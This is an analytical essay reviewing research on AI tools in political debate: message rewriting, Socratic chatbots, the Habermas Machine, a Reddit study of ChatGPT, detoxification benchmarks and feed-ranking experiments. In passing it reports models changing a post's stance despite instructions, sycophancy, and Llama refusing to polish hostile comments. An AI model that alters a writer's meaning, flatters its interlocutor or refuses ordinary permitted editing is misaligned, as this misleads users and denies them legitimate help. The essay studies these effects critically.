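To check whether the content had changed, the team grouped messages by topic using their embeddings. The topics had labels such as "Stricter gun laws" and "Self-defense and protection", and the rewritten messages fell into them in almost the same proportions as the originals. This test couldn't detect the loss in the invented message above, since both versions would probably be classed as about background checks. It also couldn't reliably detect a change of side, which is a real risk because the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested changed the stance of posts even when told to preserve their meaning. People could check this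 directly by reading each pair of messages and noting the position and reasons in both.

Later experiments also suggest that tone and opinion respond to different things. Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans talk to a chatbot, most of them to one that argued against a strong political view they held. Both a blunt and a more receptive version made people's positions less extreme than a non-political chat did. The receptive version also made people warmer towards human opponents and more willing to talk to them. In Argyle (2025), persuasive messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on reciprocity. So a tool can improve how opponents treat each other without bringing their views closer together, or the reverse.

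### Questions instead of rewording

Two experiments on deliberation.io, a website built for research on public debate, tried to change the thinking behind a message. About 5,000 people took part. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered the plan for the first, which asked whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Participants worked on their own, in one of five conditions:

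- An AI asked open questions about their argument without offering opinions or facts (Socratic dialogue).
- An AI asked what they felt about the issue, such as anger or frustration, and helped them step back from it (emotional regulation).
- An AI corrected their grammar and phrasing.
- They wrote a paragraph in support of their view, without AI.
- They waited two minutes for a page to load.

In *Beyond argumentation*, Enríquez (2025) reports that the Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than emotional regulation, grammar correction or writing alone. The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on the topics of abortion, handguns and voter ID. People with extreme views again moderated them, gave more to causes on the other side and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion and among people who were less sure of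 themselves at the start. After a month, only some of these effects remained.

People became more moderate after an AI prompted them to support their own view. Enríquez's analysis of the transcripts found that their arguments didn't get better but that they considered other perspectives more, which may explain the change. The weaker result for emotional regulation suggests that calming people down isn't enough to change their positions.

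*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) infers that encouraging humility may matter more than supplying better arguments. The experiments can't show whether this is true, since none of the conditions supplied arguments. Hruschka and Appel's chatbots did supply arguments, and they also reduced extremity.

The Socratic result has a drawback for viewpoint diversity that Argyle's assistant avoided. If people at both ends of a scale move towards the middle, their opinions become more alike, as in the squeezed row of the rent control table. The registered plan counted a move from an extreme towards the middle as a success. By that standard, it would have been a success if a women's suffrage campaigner in 1890 had come to accept votes for only some women.

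Participants felt as much in control with the Socratic AI as with the grammar checker, which Enríquez takes as a sign that they kept their autonomy. That is weak evidence, because most people in the autocomplete experiments also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

These experiments lasted minutes and involved paid volunteers. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in ordinary debate, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They concluded that after ChatGPT's launch, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative, while both became less hostile.

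To score political slant, the team counted phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" makes a comment more liberal, and "gas prices" makes it more conservative. The scale runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The researchers then compared the three months before 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

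effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

This design, called difference-in-differences, removes ordinary seasonal changes. It supports a causal claim only if, without ChatGPT, the later year would have changed in the same way as the earlier one. There is a strong reason to doubt that for political slant.

The researchers classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the whole autumn of the comparison year. Someone who happened to write about gas prices twice that September would count as a conservative. Their autumn comments would look conservative because the label was based on them, and by winter their comments would probably drift back towards their usual level. This effect, known as regression to the mean, would make both groups seem to moderate in the comparison year, whatever they believed.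 Most of the drift would be over by autumn 2022.

The study's estimates fit this explanation closely. The table, calculated from them, shows how each group's slant differed from its level in autumn 2021.

| Period | Liberals | Conservatives | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winter 2021–22 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
| Autumn 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 | −0.0063 |
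| Winter 2022–23, after ChatGPT | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | −0.0065 |

After ChatGPT's launch, liberals moved by 0.0001 and conservatives by 0.0003, both in the liberal direction, so the gap narrowed very slightly. The reported polarization of about 0.003 in each group comes almost entirely from subtracting the larger move towards the centre a year earlier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a deviation from the earlier pattern rather than an absolute divergence, but they don't consider that their way of sorting people could have created that pattern.

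The researchers also ran placebo tests, using false release dates for ChatGPT that should produce an effect near zero. When they moved the launch back a year, the effect was about as large as the main finding but in the opposite direction, with liberals and conservatives converging. They take this to rule out an existing trend towards polarization. But regression to the mean would also produce this result, because the sorting period now falls in the supposed ChatGPT year.

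The supposed effect is also largest among people with extreme scores and people who seldom comment, the groups whose labels chance would distort most. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect among infrequent commenters to heavier use of ChatGPT, because these users' comments became longer relative to the year before. But this relative increase comes mostly from the comparison year, when their comments became about three words shorter. In the ChatGPT year, the length of their comments hardly changed.

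Even taken at face value, the shift of 0.003 is small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers call it substantial because it would move a median comment into the most partisan 30% of its group. But at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so even a tiny shift moves a zero-scoring comment past many others. The phrase count also agrees only very weakly with seven other programs the researchers used to check it.

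Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the text it is answering. They found that AI-assisted replies moved towards the slant of the post above them. But they labelled a comment AI-assisted if a 2019 detector ranked it among the 30% least human-like. Three-quarters of the sample period came before ChatGPT existed, and the 2024 study of social media sites found very little AI text on Reddit nearly two years after ChatGPT's launch. Most of the comments labelled AI-assisted were therefore probably written by humans.

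The fall in hostility is more credible, because hostility barely changed in the comparison winter but fell in the ChatGPT winter. However, it fell by only about 0.004 points, or 3% of a standard deviation. The fall in toxicity was under 1% of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. The hostility score measures how close a comment's words are to "hate" and related words such as "racist", so a comment that objects to racism can count as hostile.

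The 2022 congressional elections are a further problem. They took place on 8 November, so the months before the launch included a campaign and the months after did not. There was no such election in 2021. The team ran placebo tests for slant but not for hostility. Hostility fell most among very active users, who showed the least sign of using AI, and it also fell in comments classed as human-written. The researchers suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms, but the end of the election campaign would also explain this pattern.

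### A machine that drafts a common position

The Habermas Machine writes a single statement for a whole group to endorse, rather than editing anyone's message. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. They built it at Google DeepMind from two versions of Chinchilla, an older LLM, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

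A typical group had five members, who never spoke to one another. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the process ran as follows:

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One model drafted candidate statements from these opinions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) gives the number as 16.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and a simulated election picked a winner. Repeating this produced four statements.
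4. The members ranked the four, and another election chose the group's statement.
5. Each member privately criticised that statement. The system drafted new ones from the criticisms, and the group voted again.

The elections used the Schulze method, which compares candidate statements in pairs by how many voters prefer each one. It prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written them all.

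The team also gave 75 groups a human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Group members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the team left the round of criticism out of this comparison. Outside readers rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly.

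Members' own opinions also converged. The team measured agreement by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person switching to the majority in one group out of five. In a separate set of groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement didn't rise, which rules out simple exposure to other views as the cause. The comparison doesn't show that the machine works better than a live discussion, because those groups didn't have one.

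### What happened to the minority

To see how much influence dissenters had, the team placed each opinion and each statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree", using embeddings. It then estimated the weight w in this formula:

statement = w × minority's average + (1 − w) × majority's average

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the criticisms it rose to 0.36, giving them somewhat more influence on the wording than their numbers alone would have. If the majority stood at 80 on a 100-point scale and the minority at 20, this change would move the statement from about 63 to 58.

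Their influence on opinions was smaller. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The imbalance is greater than it looks because, in a group split three to two, three people could join the minority and only two could join the majority. If everyone were equally likely to switch, the minority would grow more often.

The weight also doesn't measure whether a statement includes the minority's reasons, since a statement can move five points towards the minority just by becoming vaguer. The five-point figure is also approximate, because the team's embeddings explained only about 41% of the variation in members' own ratings of their positions.

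The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose again, and the researchers found some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, a considerable shift if the machine caused it. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and how opinions moved, but a replication by the same team with the same machine can't rule out a bias that all the groups shared.

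*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a different doubt, which is that high ratings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or were just given a sentence nobody minds. Almost anyone could endorse "Immigration policy should be fair and well managed", for example. The change in members' private positions suggests that more than wording was involved, but it doesn't show that they understood one another's reasons.

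According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so building a machine to maximise endorsement misapplies his theory. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the debate. That defence holds only if the statement reports the dissent accurately.

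Accuracy may get harder to maintain as groups grow, because a summary can more easily leave out one dissenter in a thousand than one in five. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could handle a thousand opinions at once, though they tested no more than five. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had LLMs summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model tested was worse at representing people who considered themselves in the minority than at representing everyone else.

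### Who bears the cost of civility

Critics of civility norms object that staying polite is harder for some people than for others. If a rifle collector and a parent whose daughter died in a school shooting are both told to stay calm about gun laws, only the parent has to hide grief. Validating an opponent's view is also easier in an argument about tax rates than in one about whether you should be allowed to marry. Critics call it tone policing when people respond to the anger in a complaint and ignore the complaint itself.

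Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that emotional reactions help people understand the values behind a disagreement, and that the Habermas Machine removes these reactions by keeping participants apart. He adds that Tessler's team never measured whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

Unchecked hostility can also narrow the range of viewpoints in a debate, because its targets may leave. Argyle and colleagues cite research that links hostility to withdrawal from politics and public life, and note that many people avoid political discussion online. They accept the concern about overvaluing civility, so they defined a good conversation as one in which people feel respected and understood.

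Their data give the objection some support. The assistant's users did the extra work of being courteous, but it was their partners who enjoyed the conversation more. The assistant also offered suggestions whatever the tone, so it would soften messages that were firm but not rude. But users could refuse, and did so about a third of the time. To test the objection properly, researchers would need to compare people who have lost someone to gun violence with people who have not, instead of averaging over everybody. They could then see who accepts the suggestions, what they give up and whether their partners take them more seriously as a result.

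There is less support for the claim that softer language keeps people talking. About 44% of participants were in chats that reached full length, and the share was nearly the same with and without the assistant. This is a weak test, because the participants were paid strangers and many may have left because they were bored or busy. On Reddit, a friendlier forum might have encouraged the less active users, but they posted hardly more often after hostility fell. This is also a weak test, because hostility fell so little and the sample left out anyone who hadn't commented in 2021, including people who were already staying away because of the hostility.

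Stricter moderation can also make a debate seem less fair. In an experiment in Singapore, *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) found that people on lightly moderated platforms considered the resulting policy more legitimate and gave more credit to their discussion partners' claims than people on heavily moderated ones. The study concerned moderation in general rather than rewording, but Argyle's assistant was meant to encourage a similar feeling that opponents have a valid point.

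Much of the dispute concerns tools that treat all strong feeling as a problem. An assistant could step in only when a message insults the other person, and mark the insult without suggesting new wording. A bereaved parent could then express as much anger about a law as before. A platform could also leave the wording alone and change which posts people see, but this gives it more control over who gets heard.

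## Polite rewrites that hide who is hostile

Swearing, capital letters and repeated exclamation marks help readers judge how angry a writer is. An assistant that softens a message removes these clues along with the insults. Chen and Chen measured how much a reader can still learn about the writer from the softened message.

The study used 33,841 English messages that people had already labelled for qualities such as toxicity, politeness, irony, empathy or distress. The researchers gave each message to four open models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." As a control, they translated every message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it.

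The readers in this study were programs. For each quality, the team trained a language model called RoBERTa-large to predict the human ratings from unpolished messages. It then read new messages before and after polishing. Chen and Chen call the share of its ability that survives retention:

retention = correlation with human ratings after polishing / correlation before polishing

The correlation is 1 if the program ranks the messages exactly as people did, and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to theirs. For toxicity, it was 0.830 on the original comments and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B had polished them, which is 42% of the original value.

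| Rewritten by | Original wording changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Distress kept | Irony kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% | 101% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 101% |
| Back-translation | 21% | 92% | 89% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 76% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 86% | 101% |

(A figure above 100% means that the program ranked the polished messages slightly better than the originals.)

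Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss of information about toxicity, because back-translation changed about as much of the text as Qwen2.5-7B did but kept far more of that information. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. Style guides advise against profanity and repeated punctuation, but people also use them to show anger.

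Across 14 combinations of model and request, including back-translation, toxicity retention fell by an average of 9.7 points for each additional tenth of a message rewritten, and politeness retention fell by 7.8. The drop was 2.1 points for distress and less than one for irony and empathy. Retention also depends on what a model changes. When the team asked Llama to preserve the writer's exact tone, it changed about as much text as before (37%) but kept 64% of the toxicity signal instead of 42%. Qwen3-14B changed almost nothing when given the same request.

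Both models can hide hostility, depending on the request, although the table makes the problem look like Llama's alone. When asked to make messages sound more professional, Qwen3-14B kept 60% of the toxicity signal and Llama kept 28%. When asked to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation, both kept at least 98%.

### Losses a reader can and can't correct

Suppose a polisher changes "idiotic" to "unwise" but leaves "mistaken" alone. A reader used to the tool can learn that "unwise" stands for an insult. If the polisher changes both words to "unwise", the two messages become identical, and even an experienced reader can't tell which writer was insulting. Chen and Chen call the first kind of loss a shift and the second a collapse.

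To separate them, the team retrained the reader on polished messages. On Llama's versions, its correlation with human toxicity ratings had fallen from 0.830 to 0.345. Retraining raised it to 0.533, recovering 39% of the loss. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. The team also had an LLM rate the messages, then told it that an AI had polished them and asked it to judge what the original writer felt. This recovered only 6% of the LLM's loss on toxicity.

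Chen and Chen conclude that the remaining loss is mostly a collapse that no reader could undo, but the test can't establish that. The retrained reader learned from fewer than 4,000 comments in a single training run, and a better one might find clues it missed. The 61% it failed to recover is therefore an upper estimate of the permanent loss.

Still, Llama's polishing probably removed much of the information about toxicity. The team split the variation in the program's toxicity scores into a part that followed the human ratings and a remainder. Polishing cut the first part from 0.66 to 0.04 but the remainder only from 0.33 to 0.29. Removing meaningless variation would have mainly reduced the remainder.

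Polishing changed the most hostile messages the most. It lowered toxicity readings by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth of messages, compared with 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. In one pair of comments, the reading for the milder one, which people had rated 0.17 for toxicity, fell from 0.33 to 0.04. The reading for the hostile one, which people had rated 0.89, fell from 0.93 to 0.01, so its writer now looked like the milder of the two.

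Llama also refused to polish 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity set, nearly all of them at the hostile end. The retention figures exclude these comments. If each refusal were counted as the text the writer sent, toxicity retention would be 31%. Chen and Chen describe these writers as silenced, which is too strong when people choose to use the tool and still have their original text. It would be accurate if a platform sent every comment through Llama and published only the result. The three Qwen models almost never refused.

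### Looking for the most hostile tenth

Chen and Chen then simulated ranking writers by toxicity, as a moderation team might to decide whose comments to check first. A random half of the writers polished their messages with Llama. Among the most hostile tenth of writers, the ranking correctly identified 73% of those who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who used Llama. In a pool of 1,000 writers, with 50 of the 100 most hostile using Llama, it would find about 37 of the 50 who wrote unaided and three of the 50 who used Llama.

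This would barely show in an overall quality score. A standard measure that compares the top of a ranking with the ideal order fell only from 0.89 to 0.85, probably because other fairly hostile writers, who hadn't polished their text, moved up into the vacant places.

The simulation uses the model with the greatest losses and assumes that hostile people are as likely to polish their messages as anyone else. They may do so less often if they enjoy being rude, or more often if they want to avoid a ban. The study also provides little evidence about large commercial models or other languages. No person read the polished messages, and a friend who knows how the writer usually sounds might notice a change that a program trained on strangers' comments would miss.

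### When losing the signal is the purpose

People often use rewriting tools to hide their anger. A tenant who writes a furious email about a leaking roof may want the landlord to respond to the leak, not the swearing. Chen and Chen add that polishing gives people some privacy, because others can use what they read of someone's emotions against them. But the same edit does harm if the landlord mistakes a fourth complaint for a routine enquiry.

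The target of an insult may be glad never to see it, but a polite rewrite can also hide a threat. If a former partner types "You'll be sorry if you bring him" and the tool turns it into "I would prefer you to come alone", the recipient loses a warning and something to show the police. *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) lists the removal of evidence of abuse among the risks of automatic rewriting. A filter on the recipient's side could reduce this risk by letting the recipient click to see the original, but a tool on the sender's side can't do so without exposing a draft that the sender decided not to send.

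Whether polishing causes a problem for moderators depends on their task. If their job is to remove abusive comments, they can leave up a comment that no longer contains abuse, and they don't need to rank its writer among the most hostile. But moderators trying to recognise a harassment campaign need to know who means harm, and polishing hides that. Chen and Chen warn that people could use their measurements to tune a polisher to hide harmful intent.

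Distress followed a different pattern. Llama made writers seem more distressed, by 0.61 standard deviations at the calm end of the scale and 0.27 at the distressed end, which narrowed the gap between people who needed help and people who didn't. In the simulation, this hardly affected the ranking. But the test messages were 372 reactions to news stories, so they are a poor guide to what would happen to a message from someone in crisis.

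### How competitions score a clean rewrite

Polishing removes hostility as a side effect. Text detoxification is the task of removing it on purpose while keeping the meaning, and research teams compete at it. In the competition that Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, systems rewrote 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages. The organisers calculated a joint score:

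joint score = average of (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

All three parts run from 0 to 1. Toxicity is scored by a classifier, and such classifiers can be biased. Similarity combines how close the rewrite's embedding is to the original's (40%) and to a human rewrite's (60%). Fluency is estimated by a model developed to grade translations.

The organisers multiply the scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency because adding them would let a high score make up for a low one. For example, two systems might rewrite "The council's idiotic plan will put families on the street." One answers "Have a lovely day", which might score 1 for non-toxicity, 0.1 for similarity and 1 for fluency. The other writes "The council's foolish plan will put families on the street", which might score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. In a sum with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the pleasantry scores higher, 0.73 to 0.68.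 Multiplying gives the pleasantry 0.10 and the faithful version 0.41.

*AMEND* (Wang, 2026) uses those weights but first rejects any candidate that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency, which would rule out the pleasantry. But its tests measured toxicity with a list of words and meaning by word overlap with a human rewrite, so they can't show whether the system preserves arguments.

The next table gives average competition scores for the nine languages with training examples. The organisers graded everything twice, the second time using an LLM to judge toxicity and meaning.

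| Output | Automatic score | LLM as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0.475 | 0.432 |
| Listed words deleted | 0.536 | 0.558 |
| Best team | 0.685 | 0.812 |
| Rewrites by people | 0.854 | 0.822 |

A system that returns every text unchanged gets more than half the human score. It keeps all of the meaning, and it avoids a toxicity score of zero because the rules give that only to rewrites that are more toxic than the original. People lead in the automatic scores partly because the formula compares their rewrites with themselves. When an LLM is the judge, that lead almost disappears, and in English the best systems score higher than people.

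Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, compared such scores with native speakers' judgments in nine languages. In five of them, an older fluency measure, which counts the letter sequences a rewrite shares with a human version, had almost no correlation with people's ratings. The newer combined scores agreed with people better. But for meaning, comparing the rewrite only with the original worked better in five languages than also comparing it with a human rewrite. The comparison with a human rewrite now makes up most of the similarity score.

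That comparison also affects what counts as a good rewrite. For the French part of the competition, an LLM judged that 24% of the human rewrites were less emotionally intense than the originals, and that another 62% had a slightly different tone. The organisers took this as a sign of effective detoxification. A system that removed the insult but kept all the anger could therefore get a lower similarity score than one that also softened the anger.

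Developers can also optimize a system for the score. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates 180 candidate rewrites of each Tatar sentence and chooses among them using a toxicity classifier and embeddings of the same kind as the competition uses for grading. It scored 0.695 on the competition's Tatar sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.562 and GPT-5 Chat 0.539, both below a program that deletes listed words (0.579). The two LLMs removed more toxicity than the deletion program but scored much lower on similarity. We can't tell from the score whether the LLMs lost the point of the sentences or expressed it in other words.

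### Sentences the tests leave out

Competition organisers exclude sentences that nobody could make harmless without changing their meaning. This is reasonable, since "people like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" has no harmless version. But in the main French source, a filter removed about half of the highly toxic sentences and only 22% of the moderately toxic ones, so the scores are least informative about the most hostile messages, where Chen and Chen found the greatest loss.

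Dang and D'Elia (2025) point out in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* that the competition also covers only explicit toxicity, not polite intolerance or sarcasm. Their system had the best average automatic score, but when they read 150 of its rewrites in each language, they found errors that the average didn't reflect. In Hebrew, where many of the sentences were about politics, systems often deleted criticism that wasn't toxic or left implied hostility in place. In Amharic, about 30% of the rewrites they read were ungrammatical or meaningless.

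Instructions can directly cause a model to delete political criticism. *Text Detoxification* (2025) prints a prompt that instructs a model to remove "politically sensitive material" along with insults and threats, while preserving the original viewpoint. One of its worked examples rewrites the claim that the Catholic church is more welcoming to an unrepentant serial rapist than to a married gay man as "The church is full of unrighteous people". This replaces an accusation of an institutional double standard, which the church's defenders could dispute, with an insult to churchgoers. The dissent is lost, but some of the hostility remains. An essay-editing model can reverse a writer's stance by accident, but here a developer gave the model an example of removing the criticism to follow.

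### A Chinese dataset that keeps the complaint angry

*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who complains about a slow delivery using words such as "trash" and "idiot". A keyword filter blocks the message, and a typical LLM rewrites it so politely that the service agent misunderstands the customer's mood. The team built a dataset of 1,556 toxic sentences and dialogues with rewrites that remove the abuse but still sound dissatisfied. An LLM drafted the rewrites, and native speakers corrected most of them.

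They then tested 17 LLMs and used a classifier to sort the rewrites into toxic, neutral (free of abuse but still negative) and polite. GPT-4o did best, with 67% neutral, 18% toxic and 15% polite. OpenAI's o1 was too polite only 5% of the time, but 39% of its rewrites still counted as toxic. Llama3-8B had high rates of both errors (35% toxic and 22% polite). These models are now old, but the results illustrate why a toxicity score isn't enough, since by that measure an overly polite rewrite is a complete success.

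When annotators compared a neutral and a polite rewrite of the same message, they chose the neutral one in 79 cases out of 100. They were judging which version better preserved the user's intent while removing toxicity, so their choice is weak evidence of which one customers would rather send or service agents would rather receive.

The dataset's creators deliberately limited it to protecting expressions of ordinary frustration. They left out hate speech and attacks on groups, and annotators discarded 2,856 of the 5,132 remaining candidates as too toxic to rewrite. The dataset contains only about 34 conversations with several turns. On these, the toxicity classifier accepted less than 56% of the rewrites from even the strongest models, perhaps because the hostility had built up over several messages.

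### One post in four varieties of Arabic

For AraDetox, El-Haj had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 10,500 harmful social media posts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and in Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, producing 84,000 rewrites. El-Haj instructed the models to remove insults, slurs and threats but keep the meaning, target and stance.

Three native speakers checked 2,400 of the rewrites. They found that 87% to 93% had removed the offence and 86% to 93% had preserved the meaning, depending on the model and variety. Embedding similarity scores did not reveal the failures. They averaged about 0.93, and none in the dataset fell below 0.7.

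The annotators also found new content in 12% to 25% of the rewrites, most often when GPT-5 wrote in a dialect. One of El-Haj's examples suggests how this happens. The insult "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes a statement that the other person is behaving unacceptably. El-Haj presents this as preserving the criticism, but the original only returns an insult. The writer may not have meant to accuse the other person of bad conduct.

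Sentiment classifiers rated fewer posts as negative after rewriting in Modern Standard Arabic than after rewriting in the dialects. They rated 72% to 75% of the original posts as negative, compared with 49% to 60% of the Modern Standard Arabic rewrites and 65% to 74% of the dialect rewrites. A platform that rewrote everything in Modern Standard Arabic might therefore remove more of the displeasure in posts, along with the dialect. However, part of the difference could come from how the classifiers respond to formal language.

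These results don't show whether a system can preserve a writer's own dialect, because the models rewrote every post in all four varieties, whatever variety its author had used. The annotators also didn't judge whether the dialects sounded authentic. The vocabulary of GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine versions resembled Egyptian text more than the intended dialect, though that may partly reflect the topics in the reference texts. A rewrite could remove a Gulf speaker's insult and keep the criticism, but use words that people from the Gulf wouldn't use.

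Protasov and colleagues think detoxification tools should offer suggestions and leave the final choice to the user. The Gulf speaker could then reject the rewritten post. But this choice protects users less than it seems to, because people often accept AI text without changing it, as Röttger's writers usually did. Highlighting what a rewrite removed or added would at least make a missing accusation easier to notice.

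## Reordering feeds and leaving the words alone

A rewriting tool can leave in an insult, drop an argument or add a claim the author never made. Ranking avoids these errors because it changes only how many people see a post.

Platforms control their feeds, which used to make it hard for outsiders to study ranking. Researchers now ask volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepts the feed and rearranges it before it appears.

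### Ten days of moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025. An LLM checked each political post for eight features:

- hostility towards the other party's supporters
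- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with opponents
- biased treatment of political facts

A post counted as polarizing if it had at least four of these, as about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds did. After three days with no changes, the extension spent a week moving polarizing posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

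The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarizing posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. There was no later survey, so we don't know whether the change lasted. Time spent on X didn't change significantly, nor did likes or reposts.

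"We didn't remove anything," Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, citing concerns about censorship. But moving the posts down reduced participants' exposure to them by 91%, which is close to removal for an author who wants to be read.

Piccardi and colleagues measured how many polarizing posts people saw, but their main results don't show whether the range of views changed. The remaining posts may have covered the same opinions in calmer language, or left out the views of people who reject compromise on principle.

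### Five algorithms during an election

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three algorithms through a competition and added two based on newer Perspective classifiers, which score qualities such as compassion as well as toxicity. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, helped fund the study. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

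The table shows each algorithm's effect on an index of affective polarization, which combines people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from that party. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 |
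| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, often with ones that defy political stereotypes, such as a liberal who doubts the benefits of immigration | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that an LLM expects both average Democrats and average Republicans to value | −0.011 |
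| Add News | Adds posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* |

The first two algorithms are the only ones that just reorder posts. The difference between them could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that moving toxic posts down is necessary.

Across all five algorithms, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People typically felt about 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other. This gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which was not significant at the 5% level on its own. About half of the fall in the index seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The researchers found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with opponents, well-being or knowledge of the news.

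The effect on engagement differed by platform. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Participants used the sites for only a few minutes a day on their computers, so these are changes of about 7% to 11%. The exception on X was Diverse Approval, which reduced use by half a minute.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Challenging Stereotypes may have removed posts they valued. Add News removed nothing, so participants may have found the news itself unpleasant.

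The team recorded the 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, but left the analysis of how much political and toxic content they contained to a companion study. The published results therefore don't show whether the range of views grew or shrank. Diverse Approval gives the most reason for concern. It replaced political posts with ones that GPT-4o mini had rated at least 3 out of 5 for both parties, and nobody systematically checked those ratings against people's opinions. From mid-November, it also excluded local politics from the replacements. Even a politely worded complaint about the closure of a town's only clinic could disappear from the feed.

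### The people who left

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 55% kept it for a week and 22% completed the final survey. Everyone saw their normal feed for at least two weeks before an algorithm changed it, so people who left in the first week can't have been reacting to the new ranking. Their absence limits whom the results describe but doesn't bias the comparison between groups.

People dropping out of the study could bias the result. About 53% of the sample completed at least one of the two later surveys, and the rate was similar for people with and without a new algorithm. The analysis also compares people with their own earlier answers, so losing hostile people wouldn't by itself look like a fall in hostility. But the algorithm may still have affected which people stayed.

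Suppose an algorithm lowered polarization by 0.2 standard deviations in half of its users and raised it by 0.2 in the other half, so that the true average effect was zero. If 60% of the first half answered a later survey but only 46% of the second half did, the overall completion rate would still be 53%. Yet among those who answered, polarization would appear to fall by an average of 0.026 standard deviations, almost exactly the reported effect.

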